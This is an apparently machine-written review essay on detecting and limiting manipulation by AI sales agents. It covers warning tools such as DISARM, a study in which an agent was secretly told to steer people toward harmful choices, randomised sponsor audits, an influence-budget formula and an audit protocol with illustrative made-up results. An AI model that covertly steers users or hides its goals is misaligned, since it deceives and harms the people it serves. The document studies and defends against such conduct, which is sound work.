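Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that timely warnings that demand little effort may work better than ones that make people reflect, but their experiment is too small to establish this. Only the dismissible warning differed significantly from no help. The difference between the two kinds of warning could be due to chance, and the briefings may have helped too.

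The warnings were also often wrong. In the two groups with the dog, the monitor flagged about 4 of the 18 messages that were supposed to be neutral and missed about 1 of the 10 manipulative ones. Judging by the script, roughly three in ten warnings were false alarms. Unplanned manipulation explains few of these, since two of the researchers read 99 of the neutral messages and each found manipulation in only 2. The published compliance rate counts only choices the agent tried to steer, so it doesn't show whether false alarms made people reject good suggestions as well.

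### Naming the tactic and the hidden goal

DISARM, a tool built by Smith and colleagues, points out manipulative replies during the conversation and explains them. After the agent's third reply, users see a notice that the agent could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply shows whether the pressure is emotional, cognitive or social. Users who click on a reply see the manipulative words highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden goal it may serve. They can also open a summary of how often the agent has used such tactics.

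Smith and colleagues dropped an earlier version of DISARM with a permanent side panel after interviewing 12 people, who rarely used it and found it overwhelming. They then tested DISARM on 488 Americans who asked an agent for everyday advice, 238 of whom had the tool. The agent ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and secretly tried to steer everyone toward something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. Each participant sent seven to ten messages. Before and after the conversation, they rated a statement that the agent was trying to make them believe.

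Beliefs moved 15.3 points toward the agent's goal on a 100-point scale without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. After adjusting for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). Unlike participants in the other experiment, people who used DISARM noticed more of the manipulation. They rated the advice as more biased (5.6 against 4.3 on a seven-point scale) and were much less likely to think the agent had good intentions. Both tools named the suspected kind of manipulation, but DISARM also let people see the manipulative words and the agent's hidden goal, which may explain why the two results differ.

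DISARM had a smaller effect on whether people intended to follow the advice than on how ethical they thought the agent was. The experiment did not record what people decided. People who had DISARM went along with the agent in about 40% of their messages, including those sent before the first warning. They questioned its arguments in 28% and its motives in fewer than 5%. Those who went along more often also tended to change their beliefs more, but this may only be because people who were already persuaded had less reason to argue.

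The 78% reduction could be too high, because people who have just read that a chatbot is manipulating them may report an unchanged belief when they think that is the right answer. It could also be too low. The software offered people topics they had first rated low, and low ratings tend to rise when people give them again, even if nothing has happened in between. Part of the movement in both groups may therefore have had nothing to do with the agent. If that part was 2 points, the agent moved people by 13.3 points without DISARM and 1.3 with it, a reduction of 90%.

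DISARM never had to detect anything, which is a more serious problem for real use. Before each reply, the agent recorded its intended tactic and goal, and DISARM displayed this record. A shop that hides its agent's goal won't publish such a record, and the researchers' attempt to identify tactics and goals from the text alone had failed. They also didn't test the warnings on an honest agent. Calling good advice manipulative might reduce its influence just as much, in which case a tool with many false alarms would protect people mainly by making them ignore advice in general.

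### Randomising the sponsor

An auditor can measure how many people an agent steers, which monitors and warnings don't do, by randomising which product is sponsored, as Salvi and colleagues did. If software randomly picks one of k matching products as the sponsored one, people should choose it 1/k of the time without steering. Any share above 1/k is an induced choice shift.

An audit needs fewer choices when the baseline is known in advance. With five products, an auditor would need about 530 choices to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25%. If the auditor had to estimate the 20% from a separate control group, the same test would take about 2,200 choices.

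Real sponsors pay to promote particular products, so a shop may be unwilling to choose which product to promote at random. It could instead leave a sponsor's name out of the agent's instructions in a random half of the conversations where the sponsor's shirt is a match. The difference in how many people choose the shirt between the two halves is again an induced choice shift. This version needs a larger sample, and the shop has to persuade the sponsor to give up half of its promotion temporarily.

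Both versions of the audit can miss steering that an agent learned in training. Suppose a shop trained its agent to increase profit margins, and the agent learned to push premium shirts on everyone. It might do so whichever sponsor its instructions named, in which case the audit would find no shift. Detecting this steering requires comparing the agent with a different one. The audit also measures an average, so it could miss a small group of heavily pressured shoppers unless the auditor knew which group to examine.

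### Asking what people want

Ratings taken before and after the conversation can help explain why a user's choice shifted, but the questions have to separate what the user wants from what the user believes. One way to do this is to state the facts in the question.

In the worked example, the shopper values a year of wear at 5 euros at first and at 7 euros after the agent's talk of comfort and style. The auditor could ask her to choose between a 6-euro shirt that lasts two years and a shirt that lasts three years, and vary the price of the three-year shirt. Before the conversation, she would choose the three-year shirt at 10 euros but not at 12. Afterwards, she would choose it at 12 but not at 14. If the agent had only convinced her that its premium shirt would last four years, her answers wouldn't change, because the auditor specifies how long each shirt lasts. This assumes that she believes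 the stated lifespans, which the auditor can check by asking how long she expects each shirt to last.

Researchers can test whether a shift lasts by having the person choose again later without the agent. The person should be given the same facts both times, since otherwise a lasting change in belief could look like a lasting change in preference. The first choice also complicates the test because it can itself change preferences. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak. If an agent talks a shopper into premium cotton, she may like it more a week later because she bought it and not because of anything the agent said, though the agent would still have caused the shift by making the sale.

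All of these answers need a holdout group with a neutral agent. If an instruction makes the agent sell, the operator can create a neutral version by deleting the instruction and keeping everything else the same. If the selling comes from training, there is no instruction to delete, and the operator needs a version that it didn't train on sales. Even then, the comparison covers only what the agent says. Kanwal and Tran treat the design of the interaction, such as how a system frames options, as a separate source of influence. If both agents show premium shirts in larger pictures, the pictures affect both groups, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal that effect.

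### A budget for influence

Once an auditor has measured a shift, someone has to decide how much is too much. Kanwal and Tran propose a limit, as part of a broader framework they call Constructive Alignment. At each time t, they compare the average preferences θₜ that people would have with the agent, which follows policy π, and with a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(average θₜ under π, average θₜ under π₀)

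Here d is a measure of distance. The agent must keep the sum of Δ(t) over the whole period within an influence budget B, and keep Δ(t) at or below a cap δ at all times. The budget is a fixed limit, whereas a penalty in training would let an agent exert more influence whenever the extra margin was large enough.

Suppose θ is the value in euros that shoppers place on a year of wear, d is the difference in euros, and the baseline is a neutral agent. The budget B is 3 euros and the cap δ is 1 euro.

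| Turn | Average with the neutral agent | Average with the sales agent | Δ(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.10 | 5.40 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 5.20 | 6.00 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 5.20 | 6.60 | 1.40 |

The sum is 2.50, so the agent stays within its budget, but it breaks the cap at turn 3. The operator would have to stop it from pushing further after turn 2.

Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on how fast preferences change, but Δ(t) measures how far apart the two groups are, not how far they have moved since the last turn. An agent that raised Δ by 0.90 euros in a single message would satisfy the cap, while one that reached 1.10 euros over a year would break it. An auditor who cares about speed should limit the change in Δ from one turn to the next.

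The sum has a similar problem, because it counts a lasting shift again at every turn. A gap of only 0.10 euros would use up the whole budget in 30 turns. This may be reasonable if a lasting shift is worse than a brief one, but B has no meaning until someone decides how often to measure. The formula also compares averages, so it can miss a large shift in a few people. If an agent raised the value by 3 euros for 2% of shoppers and did not change it for anyone else, Δ would be only 0.06.

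Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave the distance, the baseline, the budget and the cap open. They say that the right baseline depends on the setting, and that for a teaching system it might be a human tutor. To apply the formula when nobody can observe preferences directly, they suggest comparing the choices people make in a fixed situation, such as the questions with stated facts. If 39% of shoppers choose the longer-lasting shirt after talking to the sales agent and 31% after talking to the neutral one, the auditor can use the difference of 8 percentage points as the distance and set the budget and cap in the same unit.

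### A protocol for a working shop

These methods would be more useful together, because each measures something the others don't. A shop that sells T-shirts could run all of them on its ordinary customers, as follows.

1. When a shopper opens the chat, software randomly gives her the neutral agent (one time in five) or the sales agent. It also randomly picks one of five similar premium brands as the sponsor, and only the sales agent's instructions name it.
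2. A random half of shoppers answer two short questions before the conversation. One asks how long they expect a premium shirt to last, and the other asks them to choose between two shirts whose prices and lifetimes it states. The agent doesn't see the answers.
3. After the conversation, all shoppers answer both kinds of question.
4. A week later, the shop sends everyone another choice between two shirts with stated facts. A few people, picked at random, receive the shirt they chose, so that the answer matters.
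5. A monitor compares how the two agents describe the sponsor's shirts and the others, and people check a sample of its alarms.

The table gives made-up results.

| Measure | Neutral agent | Sales agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the sponsor, among buyers of the five brands | 20% | 32% |
| Expects a premium shirt to last over three years, after the chat | 30% | 42% |
| Picks the longer-lasting shirt, before the chat | 30% | 30% |
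| Picks the longer-lasting shirt, after the chat | 31% | 39% |
| Picks the longer-lasting shirt, a week later | 31% | 33% |

In this example, the sales agent shifted choices toward the sponsor by 12 percentage points. It also made people more optimistic about how long premium shirts last, but that optimism can't explain the 8-point gap in the choice where the facts were stated. That gap is evidence of a preference shift. Most of that shift had disappeared a week later.

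Small lasting shifts are expensive to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 8-point gap, the shop would need about 1,800 answers in total. For the 2-point gap a week later, it would need about 27,000. If one in ten shoppers replied to the later message, collecting that many answers would take 270,000 conversations. A fifth of them, 54,000, would go to the neutral agent. If that agent earned 1.00 euro per conversation and the sales agent 1.80, as in the earlier example, the shop would give up about 43,000 euros in margin. The shoppers who reply may also differ from those who don't.

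Answering the questions can also change a shopper's preferences. A shopper who has to choose between shirts with different lifetimes may start to care about durability before the agent says anything. This effect cancels out if it is the same with both agents, but it may not be. A sales agent that talks about durability could be more persuasive with someone who has just been thinking about it. For this reason, only half of the shoppers answer questions beforehand. If the gap between the two agents is larger among these shoppers than among the others, the questions have probably made the sales agent more effective.

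This test requires the cooperation of the operator, which controls the agents, the assignment and the records. The operator could also influence the result, for example by making its sales agent less pushy during the test or by biasing the neutral agent. An independent auditor could reduce that risk by doing the random assignment, keeping copies of both agents' instructions and choosing the test dates without notice. The operator would still have to agree to these conditions and pay for a test that might show that its best-selling agent works by changing what customers want.
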